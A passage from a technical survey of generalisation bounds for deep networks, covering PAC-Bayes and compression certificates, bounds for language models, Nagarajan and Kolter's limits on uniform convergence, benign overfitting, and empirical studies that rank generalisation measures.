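Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, trained random-weight networks directly on several forms of the bound, with priors trained on half of the data. The theorem needs a bounded loss, so they kept the predicted probabilities at or above 10⁻⁵ and rescaled the cross-entropy to lie between 0 and 1. They used the certificate to choose the hyperparameters. Trying 42 million combinations would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the kl bound, so they needed no validation set.

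The table shows the error bounds that Lotfi and colleagues list for their own work and for earlier methods.

| Method | Certified network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | compressed, noisy weights | 46% | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, data-free prior | random weights | 21.7% | 49.1% | 90.0% | 100% | – |
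| Lotfi and colleagues, data-free prior | compressed | 11.6% | 32.8% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Dziugaite and colleagues, trained prior | random weights | 11% | 38% | 23% | – | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained prior | random weights | 1.5% | – | 16.7% | – | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues, trained prior | trained network plus compressed update | 1.4% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 44.4% | 40.9% |

With the same method, using a trained prior lowers the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% and the ImageNet bound from 93.5% to 40.9%. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this gain explains little. The theorem constrains only the change from the prior to the posterior, so it doesn't account for how the prior came to be good. In their runs, almost all the learning happened while training the prior, and the KL fell nearly to the part that comes from choosing the subspace dimension.

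A PAC-Bayes bound with a data-dependent prior is close to Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data. With a million weights and 25,000 evaluation images, the bound is the error on those images plus about 2.4 percentage points, while Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.8. When Lotfi and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality to the prior alone, the result was competitive with published data-dependent bounds and sometimes better.

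A prior can also come from a different dataset. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered one bound on CIFAR-10 test error from 58.2% to 35.1%. The 35.1% bound accounts for everything the network learned from CIFAR-10 images, but not for what it learned from ImageNet.

### The improvements of 2025

In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues returned to data-free priors and improved the training objective. Earlier work minimised explicit upper limits on the kl bound, because the bound itself has no explicit formula. They point out that its gradient does have one. Let p be the training error, C the KL term and q the bound, so that kl(p‖q) = C. Differentiating this equation shows how q responds to small changes in p and C. At p = 20% and q = 34%, for example, one more percentage point of training error raises the bound by 1.16 points, and an increase of 0.01 in C raises it by 1.6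 points. An optimiser can therefore balance training error against the KL term in the correct ratio.

The experiments used ten-class MNIST and a fully connected network with 600 neurons in each hidden layer. The standard objective gave a bound of 42.5%, and the best of the new ones gave 33.5%. The random-weight network with the 33.5% bound had a test error of 16.3%, and the network at the mean weights had 9.6%. A further correction for the difference between cross-entropy and the error rate lowered the best bound to 32.5%. But tuning a multiplier on the KL term as well brought every objective, including the standard one, to 31.5%, so the new objectives mainly reduce the need for tuning rather than tighten the best bound.

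García-Pérez and colleagues report bounds of 73.8% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10 for convolutional networks with between 9,946 and 315,722 weights. With larger networks, the posterior collapsed onto the prior and the bounds were vacuous. They call their results the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but Lotfi and colleagues reported a smaller bound, 58.2%, three years earlier.

In the same month, Rouchouse and colleagues tested their rescaling method on a CIFAR-10 network with 86% test accuracy, which is closer to normal practice than the accuracy of the networks in the other data-free experiments.

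### A claim about unmodified networks

These bounds all apply to noisy or compressed networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 standard ImageNet classifiers exactly as trained, with up to 645 million weights. One of the lowest is 30.0%, for a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%.

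Their method divides the images into K = 200 regions and counts the number nᵢ of training images in each. For the error rate, with their parameter choices, the bound is

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(û ln 25) + g, where

û = γ/2n + (γ²/2) Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)² + γ²√((2/n) ln(2K/δ)),

g = (1 + √2)√(ln(4K/δ)) · (Σᵢ √nᵢ)/n + 4T ln(4K/δ)/n.

Here γ is about 1.03, δ is 0.01 and T is the number of regions that contain training images. Neither û nor g depends on the network, so the bound is the training error plus a constant.

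With the best choice of regions, the reported bound exceeds the training error by 26.49 points for 21 of the 30 networks. Each of the other nine bounds equals 26.49 plus the training error of a different network in the list, so some rows are probably out of order. The formula gives 25.9 points for 200 equally full regions.

No such constant can be valid for every trained model. The lookup-table learner would get a certificate of 26.5%, although it is wrong on every new input. The Inception network that fitted 95.2% of ImageNet's random labels would get about 31%, although its true error is 99.9%. Both cases are counterexamples to the theorem as stated, because it assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and explicitly allows the model to depend on the training set.

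The proof conditions on the trained model and then mistakenly treats the training examples in each region as fresh draws. That step would be valid if the model were fixed in advance. But if we know the contents of a lookup table, we also know which examples were in the training set, and the table's loss is 0 on those examples, whereas it would be 1 on fresh ones.

Using the error on held-out images instead of the training error would repair the proof, but the method would then have no advantage over applying Hoeffding's inequality to the held-out error directly. With the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Hoeffding's inequality adds about half a percentage point, compared with 26 for the method.

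Than and Phan also find that a measure of how a network's errors are spread over the regions has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. The correlation isn't surprising, because they compute the measure from errors on the validation set, which makes it a reweighted test error.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The usual loss is the number of bits per token, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂ 50,257 = 15.62 bits, and a bound of 15.62 or more is vacuous. A bound of 12 bits would mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is at least 1 in 4,096.

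Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary limits the loss. With 10% weight on the uniform guess, the loss can't exceed 18.9 bits per token, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token. The complexity term of the bound has to be multiplied by the range of the loss, which is about 18.8 bits here.

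The tokens of a document also depend on each other. One can treat whole documents as the independent examples, but there are far fewer of them. For a model that compresses to 1 MB and a training set of a million documents with 1,000 tokens each, the bound on the gap is 18.8 × √(b ln 2/2n) = 32 bits per token, which is vacuous.

Treating tokens as the data points avoids this. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on a token and its expected value given the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences with this property. With n = one billion tokens, the gap in the example drops to 1 bit. However, the guarantee covers only new next tokens after the passages in the training data, not new documents.

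Two 2024 papers by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues derived bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, the second using tokens as data points. According to Than and Phan, both rely on quantisation, fine-tuning and compression, so the guarantees apply to the altered models, and compression sometimes left a model of low quality.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss using the number of internal features active on a calibration sample instead of the number of weights. With 200,000 calibration tokens, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Uniform guessing has a loss of 17.97 bits for Gemma-2B. The bounds correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 12,000 for the correct token, both very low for a working language model. With 32,000 calibration tokens, the GPT-2 bound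 rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous. Almost all the available features were active (24,399 of 24,576 for GPT-2), so the bound doesn't depend on a small set of features.

Prompts are much easier to certify than weights. If the language model stays fixed and we choose only a 20-token prompt for a classification task, the description takes 312 bits at 15.62 bits per token. With 1,000 labelled examples, the generalisation gap is then at most about 33 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that uninformative priors can make such bounds vacuous when examples are few, and uses more informative ones. If a language model served as the prior and needed 4 bits per token for an ordinary sentence, a 20-token prompt of that kind would take 80 bits and the bound would fall to about 17 points.

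### Certificates and test sets

A simpler alternative is to count the network's errors on held-out labelled examples. If it makes k errors on m examples, the exact binomial bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability at least δ. Dziugaite and Roy found that a bound computed this way from the 10,000 MNIST test images was half a percentage point above the measured error. For the first network in their table, that gives a bound of about 2.3%, while the PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy version of the network was 16.1%.

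Another way to compare the bounds is by the number of held-out images that would give an equally good guarantee. This number is about ln(1/δ)/kl(p‖q), where p is the error rate and q is the bound. It is about 40 for the noisy network, with p = 3.4% and q = 16.1%, and about 80 for the compressed MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues, with p of about 4% and q = 11.6%. The bound for the compressed network uses 60,000 images.

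A PAC-Bayes certificate could still be tighter than a held-out bound if holding back data made the model worse, but the extra training data would have to improve the network by more than the KL term adds to the bound. Suppose we have 10,000 examples, hold back half of them, and the network makes no errors on the held-out half. At δ = 0.05 the held-out bound is 0.06%. A PAC-Bayes certificate that uses all 10,000 examples with no training errors gives 0.08% even if the KL is zero.

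This is possible for models with very short descriptions. If we held back 100 of 1,000 labelled examples and saw 5 errors on them, the bound would be about 10.2%. To match that bound, a model with no errors on all 1,000 would need a description of at most 145 bits. An 80-bit prompt meets this limit, but none of the trained image networks above comes near it.

Reusing a test set weakens its guarantee only modestly. If we pick the best of a million fixed models on the same 10,000 images, a union bound raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 percentage points to 2.9. The guarantee is lost only if the choice of candidate models depended on the test images in ways the union bound doesn't account for.

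Certificates are therefore more useful for explaining a low error, which a test set doesn't do, than for guaranteeing it. The subspace bounds connect the error to the length of the trained network's description, which changes with shuffled labels, shuffled pixels and pre-training roughly as the test error does. The connection is only one-way, since Lotfi and colleagues don't claim that networks which generalise must be compressible. They also leave open how the original network's error relates to that of its compressed version.

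## When uniform convergence cannot explain generalisation

Most of the bounds below 1 for deep networks apply to modified networks, with noise in the weights or a compressed description. Norm bounds for unmodified trained networks are far above 1. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) doubt that better proofs would bring these bounds down. They measured how existing bounds change with the number of training examples n, and then constructed learning problems in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous although the trained classifier rarely errs.

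### Bounds that grow with the training set

Their main experiment used five-layer fully connected networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained with stochastic gradient descent at batch size 1 and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10, which makes runs with different n comparable. They then evaluated two bounds that contain the product of the layers' spectral norms: the covering-number bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and the PAC-Bayes margin bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. These are the growth rates in several settings:

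| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 or faster |
| Width 128 | – | n^0.94 |
| Width 2,000 | – | n^0.79 |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) |

In the first setting, four times as much data cuts the test error by 45% and multiplies the bounds by 2.6.

The bounds grew because of the size of the weights. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, so dividing by √n could not offset them. Belkin and colleagues had seen kernel norms grow with n because of label noise, but the labels here had no added noise. Measuring distance from a better centre would not help much, since two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Raising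 the margin threshold to the median training margin slowed the growth of the bounds to n^0.48, but it counted half of the training set as errors.

As the training set grows, the bounds follow the error more closely with larger batches, but at batch size 32 they still fall only about half as fast. With 16,384 training examples, small batches gave slightly lower test error than large ones, but their bounds were about two orders of magnitude larger.

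### A classifier and its mirrored data set

To find out whether uniform convergence itself is at fault, Nagarajan and Kolter gave it every advantage. A proof usually covers a whole ball of weight settings, most of which training would never reach. They kept only the classifiers that the training algorithm actually outputs on data from the given distribution, and let the proof ignore an unlucky fraction δ of data sets. Formally, choose a collection 𝒮 of data sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let H contain the classifiers learned from them. The tightest uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice of 𝒮 gives to

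sup over S in 𝒮 and h in H of |R(h) − R̂_S(h)|,

where R̂_S is the empirical risk on S.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one signal coordinate (the paper allows several), equal to 2y/√n, and D noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables with variance 32/D. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y·f(x) on every training example. The signal weight becomes 2√n, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

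The signal adds 2√n × 2/√n = 4 to the score y·f(x) of every input. The noise adds something different in each case:

- On a training example, the noise lines up with its own copy in the weights and adds about 32. The score is about 36.
- On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). The score is about 4.
- On a mirrored training example, which has the same signal and label but the opposite sign on every noise coordinate, the noise subtracts 32. The score is about −28.

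With n = 1,000 and D = 20 million, the standard deviation is 0.23. The classifier then makes practically no errors on new data but misclassifies every mirrored training example.

Because normal noise is symmetric, the mirrored data set S′ is as likely as S. For a random S, four things can go wrong: S may lie outside 𝒮, S′ may lie outside 𝒮, the learned classifier h may have test error above ε, or h may classify some of S′ correctly. Each has probability at most δ, so if δ is below ¼, some S avoids all four. For that S, R(h) is at most ε and the empirical risk on S′ is 1, so the supremum is at least 1 − ε. In the example with 20 million noise coordinates and δ = 0.05, the theorem's explicit conditions hold with ε = 0.00034, so the tightest possible bound is at least 1 − ε ≈ 0.9997.

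Discarding the bad data sets doesn't help, because each classifier has a different one and together they make up nearly all data sets. A more refined description of the weights doesn't help either, because H already contains only the classifiers that training produces, and the lower bound still holds if we keep only those with test error at most ε. The ordinary norm bound is no better. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the complexity term is about 1.9 for every n.

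Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a single weight and a very good generalisation bound. But it is a different classifier, and in this example no uniform convergence argument can extend its guarantee to the original classifier.

### Only one side of the gap matters

A good classifier does badly on the mirrored data set. But an upper bound on the error only has to guard against the opposite case. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that, to guarantee good predictions, one only has to show that bad models rarely do well on the training data. The supremum of R(h) − R̂_S(h) without the absolute value is in fact at most ε here, because every classifier that we kept has a population risk of at most ε. This bound is circular as an explanation, since it assumes the low error that it should explain.

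Nagarajan and Kolter concede that their theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds, but point out that the existing techniques all control both sides. Rademacher complexity is an example. If we give each training example a random sign and mirror those with a plus, the resulting data set is as likely as the original, and the classifier learned from it misclassifies exactly the original examples that have a plus. The losses therefore match the signs as closely as losses of 0 and 1 can, so the complexity is about ½, and the bound on the generalisation gap, which is twice the complexity, is about 1.

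PAC-Bayes bounds for a noiseless classifier fail here too, although they look one-sided. Such a bound gives each learned classifier h its own noise distribution Q. The theorem then bounds kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) by a quantity C that depends on h, n and δ but not on the data set used to measure the training error. The guarantee carries over to h only if the noise does not change the predictions much. On the mirrored data set, the noisy classifier therefore has a training error near 1 and a population error near 0, so C must be large. C is equally large when we apply the bound to the original data.

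The bound from the margin method of Neyshabur and colleagues is therefore at least about 1 − 3.5ε. For methods that instead add the noise's effect on the loss, the bound is at least about 0.22, which isn't vacuous for two classes but is far above the true error. The argument doesn't cover bounds on the random-weight network itself, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy.

### How far the example extends

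A trained ReLU network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell the spheres apart. The test error fell as n^(−0.5) for training sets of n = 4,096 to 65,536 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally likely data set. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even with some 60,000 points. They also proved the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer, where the number of noise coordinates need only grow like ln n.

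The effect depends on the problem. With an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network made no errors on either the test data or the switched data, so the lower bound disappears. Nagarajan and Kolter also state that uniform convergence may still explain generalisation for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, but they consider the unregularised case the real puzzle. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give this view some support, since weight decay mostly did not stop networks from memorising random labels.

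They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations near the training points. Adding noise or compressing the network may smooth these out, which would explain why the certificates for altered networks are much better. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show it.

### Benign overfitting

Linear regression offers a cleaner test, because theorists know exactly when interpolation works there. Suppose that y = w*·x plus noise of variance σ², and that there are more coordinates than examples. The least-norm interpolant is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. It fits the noise too, yet its squared error on new examples can approach σ², the best possible value, as the number of training examples n grows. This is called benign overfitting, and it happens when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions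 and very weakly in a great many others. The interpolant fits the noise mostly through the weak directions, where new inputs vary too little for this to affect predictions much.

Bartlett and Long ask whether we can tell from the learned weights alone that this has happened. They consider any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the learned function, n and δ, holds for a broad family of distributions, and doesn't get much worse when n at most doubles. For any such bound, they construct distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the interpolant's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

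The proof pairs a benign distribution with a harmful one:

1. Start from Gaussian inputs with one strong direction and about n² very weak ones.
2. For the harmful distribution, draw a number of inputs proportional to n and let all future data come from this finite list, with fresh label noise each time. A new example now often repeats a training input. Where the interpolant has copied one noisy label, its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the excess risk doesn't vanish.
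3. For the benign distribution, keep the Gaussian inputs, so that repeats never occur, and adjust the label noise.

The least-norm solution depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. After this averaging, samples from the two distributions look the same, so the learned weights have the same distribution in both cases. A bound that depends only on the weights and is valid in the harmful case must therefore be large in the benign one. This argument does not rule out bounds that also use the training set, because the training set shows whether inputs are repeated.

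### No estimate is accurate for every target

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, shows that even a bound that depends on the learned function and the whole training set of n examples cannot be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions when the VC dimension of the class is at least 2n.

Suppose the class can label k inputs in every possible way, the data are uniform over these inputs, and the true labelling is chosen at random. A sample of size n leaves at least k − n inputs unseen. One learner happens to output the true labelling and has no error. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample, so it mislabels about half of the unseen inputs and has error at least about (k − n)/2k. The learned function and the training set have the same joint distribution for both learners. Any estimate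 of the error computed from them must therefore be off by about (k − n)/4k for one of the learners about half of the time. That is at least ⅛ when n ≤ k/2.

Much of this looseness seems harmless. A bound should be large for random labels, which makes it too pessimistic about a learner that guesses a random labelling correctly by luck, but no one needs a tight bound for that learner. Gastpar and colleagues accept that it may not be important for a bound to be tight in every case.

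Their result for bounds that also depend on the algorithm is harder to dismiss. If an algorithm learns some targets well in an overparameterised setting, then under certain conditions no estimate of its error is accurate for all targets. In their example the inputs are lists of numbers from 0 to 10, and the target is a weighted sum modulo 11. The learner picks weights from a particular family whenever a member of that family fits the data. Two different weightings disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so the learner's error is either 0 or about 0.91. Every estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 for some targets, while guessing 0 or 0.91 at random would be wrong half of the time. They recommend stating the distributions for which a bound for overparameterised models is tight, or making assumptions about the algorithm that exclude such cases.

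### Surrogates

One reply to Nagarajan and Kolter keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, choose a surrogate g that stays close to the learned predictor h and belongs to a simpler class. Then

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(h)],

and uniform convergence only has to handle the middle bracket.

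For least-norm regression, the surrogate is the interpolant fitted to the same inputs with noiseless labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is the average squared noise, about σ², so the last bracket is about σ². Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the first bracket goes to zero. The middle bracket also goes to zero, because the surrogate's population risk approaches σ² as well. Uniform convergence applied directly to the interpolants can't give this result, since Negrea and colleagues prove that the largest gap stays above 1.5σ² for any class that contains the interpolant with probability above ⅔. They treat a version of Nagarajan and Kolter's example similarly, using a surrogate that redraws part of the training data at random.

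They also point out that the learning problem in these examples changes with n. In the linear classifier above, the signal weakens and the noise must have more coordinates as the sample grows. The classical definition of uniform convergence concerns one fixed problem, so they had to extend it to sequences of problems.

The surrogate explains the error but doesn't certify it, because nobody can compute the noise-free interpolant from noisy data, and the first bracket requires detailed knowledge of the input distribution.

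### Uniform convergence over interpolators only

The other repair is to compare only predictors that fit the training data exactly. This disposes of the mirrored data set at once, because the classifier learned from S has an error of 1 on S′ and no longer counts there. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a bound of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ. With high probability, every weight vector w of length at most B with zero training error satisfies

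R(w) ≤ (1 + τ) · B² · trace(Σ)/n,

where B is at least the length of w* and τ shrinks as n grows. The main term is essentially the square of the trace bound for a linear kernel. The novelty lies in the constant, which tends to exactly 1.

The constant matters because label noise makes the weights long. If Σ₂ is the part of Σ that contains the many weak directions, the least-norm interpolant has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/trace(Σ₂)). A refined bound replaces Σ by Σ₂, and putting this length into it gives

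R(w) ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(trace(Σ₂)/n))².

This approaches σ² if trace(Σ₂) grows more slowly than n, so the growth of the norm costs exactly the unavoidable noise and nothing more.

Suppose that w* has length 1 along one strong direction of variance 1, that a million weak directions have a total variance of 100, and that σ = 1 and n = 10,000. The interpolant has length about 11, and the formula gives 1.21. The best possible risk is 1 and always predicting 0 has a risk of 2, so a bound with an extra factor of 2 would give 2.42 and be useless. The theorem doesn't apply at this sample size, because the constant in the proof may be as large as 66. With that constant and δ = 0.05, bringing τ below 0.1 takes more than three million examples.

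This doesn't contradict Bartlett and Long. Their harmful distribution gives the same input different noisy labels, which no function can fit exactly, so the theorem, which assumes zero training error, doesn't apply to it. Koehler and colleagues show that a norm can explain benign overfitting, contrary to what the experiments with kernel machines suggested, but only for Gaussian inputs and linear models. They leave the extension to other data open.

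### Hypothesis sets that depend on the data

In Nagarajan and Kolter's definition, one class H has to serve every data set. Several recent bounds instead let each training set S have its own set W_S, for example the weights that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe most of them by one template:

largest gap in W_S ≲ √((complexity of W_S + dependence of W_S on S + ln(1/δ))/n).

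The complexity can be a covering number, a fractal dimension of the training path, or a sum over the edges of the shortest tree that connects the points on the path. The middle term accounts for choosing the set after seeing the data. For the optimisers people use, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, no one has a usable upper bound on this term. In the linear example it can be infinite, because the learned weights are a deterministic, continuous function of the data.

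The newest bounds in the survey replace this term with a stability constant β, which limits how much the loss at any input changes when one training example changes. If β were 1/n at n = 50,000, the constants alone would make one such bound at least 0.11 for a loss between 0 and 1, before adding the complexity. In the linear example, replacing a training example changes the loss at its mirror image from 1 to 0, so β is at least 1 if W_S contains only the final classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as a way forward, but it would have to be a version that averages over inputs.

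Leroux and colleagues overstate the 2019 theorem when they write that any uniform bound over a fixed set "must be vacuous in deep learning" because such sets contain models that memorise noise. The theorem covers particular constructions, and Nagarajan himself limits the claim in his thesis to "some example overparameterized settings". In the two-spheres example, the effect vanishes when the radii differ more. The theorem also doesn't rely on memorisation, since it can hold when every classifier in the class has a test error of at most ε. The argument about memorising noise comes from the random-label experiments.

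### Does an explanation require universal induction?

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues argued that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of proof technique. Suppose that a function assigns one of 19 labels to each of 19 inputs, and that we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that agree with these observations, split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). We would guess f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19) fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Each formula belongs to a class of only 361 functions, and uniform convergence does not distinguish between the two classes. They argue that experience with earlier problems can't tell us which class to prefer, because learning from that experience is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

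Their answer is Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Since a program's length depends on the programming language, they measure length relative to the information already available. For someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet*, a few words can specify the whole text. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains information about the data.

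Generalisation bounds remain valid despite the counting argument because they are conditional. If a network has low training error and a short description in a code fixed beforehand, its population error is low, whatever made that possible. But by the counting argument, no bound can be small for most conceivable targets, so a small bound on real images depends on properties of the images as well as of the networks. Uniform convergence does not explain the images' contribution.

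The proposed answer resembles the bounds that count bits, but it measures description length in a universal programming language instead of a compression scheme. It has the same main difficulty, because a tight guarantee requires a very short description, and changing the language can add more bits than such a guarantee allows. Measuring length relative to existing information removes much of this difficulty, as pre-training on another dataset does, but it does not explain why the earlier information was useful.

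Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and they say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary. They make a good case that some preference among functions must come from outside the data. They also make the stronger claim that this preference must be universal induction, and support it by saying they know of no other answer.

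## Predicting test error without a guarantee

A bound has to hold for every distribution and learner that its assumptions allow, and no estimate of an overparameterised model's error can be accurate in all of these cases. A prediction without a guarantee only has to be accurate for the networks and data that people use. Some researchers have therefore tested whether the quantities in the bounds at least rank trained networks correctly by test error. Others have calculated the expected error of kernel regression, averaging over training sets instead of taking the worst case.

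### Ranking thousands of networks

A vacuous bound could still be useful if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on convolutional networks. They used three settings for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and more than 10,000 with repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, because after a fixed number of steps some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others. The training loss alone would then have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

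Jiang and colleagues computed 40 measures and compared each with the generalisation gap using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A measure's τ can be inflated by its dependence on a single hyperparameter. For example, a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would reach τ = 0.362 on these networks. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then averaged the results over all groups and then over the seven hyperparameters. This average, called Ψ, is 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

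| Measure | τ | Ψ | Groups differing in depth | Groups differing in dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior centred at zero | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
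| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Spectral margin bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

The best measure is 1/α′, where α′ is the largest proportion of its own size by which each weight can change while the training error stays at or below 10%, even under the most harmful such change. Among pairs of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, it orders about 76% correctly, slightly more than the true gap does when noise of two percentage points is added to it.

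The spectral margin bound orders only about 28% of such pairs correctly, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. It increases with depth, but the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. Dropout also usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms. The bound therefore tends to be larger when the gap is smaller, the opposite of the theory's prediction. Removing the norm from the sharpness bound made no significant difference.

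### What the averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's performance across settings, because a theory that works on average may fail completely in some situations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with various learning rates, widths, depths and training-set sizes. An "environment" is two settings that differ in one respect. Each setting is trained with ten random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks to compare. A measure's error in an environment is the share of these pairs that it orders wrongly, excluding pairs whose difference is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Its robust error is its highest error in any environment.

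They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one environment in which it ordered all the pairs wrongly. The results differed by hyperparameter:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms increased with n, mainly for shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in many environments. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness worked when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.
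- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences large enough to test, and every measure had an error near 100% in at least one of them.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The worst case is a severe criterion, since a measure fails if it does badly in just one environment out of thousands. But the averages also depend on which networks one trains. In the later study, no measure predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. Most of the networks in their study used dropout, and none in the later study did. Both studies found that spectral measures do badly on average and that the path norm and flatness measures do comparatively well.

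Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a valid bound can depend on a quantity that has no effect on the error. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with the largest possible margin. When its weights are scaled so that the smallest margin is 1, their norm gives a bound on its error. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions, so the norm is informative only because of how training produced it.

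### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

Small changes to training can also reverse a measure's behaviour. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as n grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it reached up to 10⁶ and then fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three settings.

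They also prove a result for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of the weights. Increasing the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights grow without limit, while the network computes the same function at every step as it would under the original schedule. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then grows too.

The PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred at zero was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it had nearly the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The marginal-likelihood bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis analysed in 2020 ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly. This bound doesn't depend on training at all, which partly explains why it is stable but also means that it can't reflect feature learning.

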